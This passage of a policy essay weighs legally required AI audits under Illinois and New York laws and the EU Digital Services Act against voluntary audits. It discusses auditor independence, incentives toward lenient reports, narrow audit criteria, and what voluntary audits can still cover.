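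A yearly audit also stops a company from inviting auditors only when its product is in good shape, or from ending the audits after a bad report. But an auditor who approves a developer's safeguards in January may have seen none of the models the developer is using by December. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* also reports that methods for evaluating the most advanced systems are developing more slowly than the systems themselves. Extra audits after major changes would help, though they would cost more and require auditors who may not yet exist. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the late start in Illinois gives the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

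### What it leaves, and what it can make worse

All four arrangements let the company choose and pay its own auditor. Gujarat's factories also had a legal duty to commission audits, and their auditors reported false figures until someone else assigned and paid them. None of these laws adopts that remedy, though a legislature could do so more easily than a voluntary scheme could, because the company would have no right to refuse an auditor it disliked.

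A legal requirement may even increase the demand for lenient auditors. A developer that volunteers for an audit often wants to convince doubtful customers, so it has a reason to pay for a respected auditor. A developer that only wants to avoid a fine may look for the cheapest report the regulator will accept. The regulator can counter this by rechecking some of the auditors' work, but the Comptroller's review shows that a badly run department may notice very little.

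A law also needs a criterion that a court can enforce, which favours things that are easy to count. A New York audit might catch the hiring tool that marks people down for gaps in employment if more women than men had taken time off to raise children. The audit would not show that the tool also penalised people who had been ill, because the law covers only sex and race. In one published report, the auditor Holistic AI gave no results for race. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, and most of the ratios missing for this reason were for Indigenous groups.

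A company can use a narrow audit to suggest that its product is fair in general. Under the New York law, employers only had to publish their numbers. Gerchick and colleagues recall that when the law took effect, some news outlets reported that companies would have to prove their hiring software was free of racial and sexual bias. A voluntary auditor can also give false assurance, but the public may trust a report more if it believes the government stands behind it.

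### What remains for voluntary audits

The Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring an ethical audit, but only for the largest platforms and search engines. Local Law 144 covers one ethical question about one type of product. The audits in Illinois and under the White House accord focus on controlling dangerous AI and barely address whether a product treats its users fairly. MultiState notes that the American state laws on advanced AI cover only the most severe harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction.

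None of the four laws would require an audit of the benefits chatbot. It doesn't select job applicants, it has far fewer than 45 million users, and its vague advice about appeals doesn't meet the legal definition of a catastrophe. The university team would still need the developer's invitation, but it could then examine matters that none of these laws would make an auditor consider for such a product, such as whether callers had agreed to the use of their recordings and whether the welfare office should use a chatbot at all. It could also start before the launch, when changes are cheaper.

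Voluntary audits are also useful for companies that the law covers. A New York employer could ask its software supplier to let auditors examine the training data or test how the software treats applicants with disabilities. A large AI developer could let auditors study how its model treats people who write in broken English, while another audit firm does the compulsory work on catastrophic risks. Auditors can also test new methods in voluntary audits before legislators make those methods compulsory.

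Companies may stop inviting voluntary auditors once they have a legally required report to show. Managers may feel that one audit a year is enough, and customers may not know how little it covered. Legislators could discourage this by requiring every published summary to list the main ethical questions the auditor did not examine. For example, if the auditor had not checked how a hiring tool treated disabled applicants, an employer that advertised the tool as "independently audited" would have to publish that omission.
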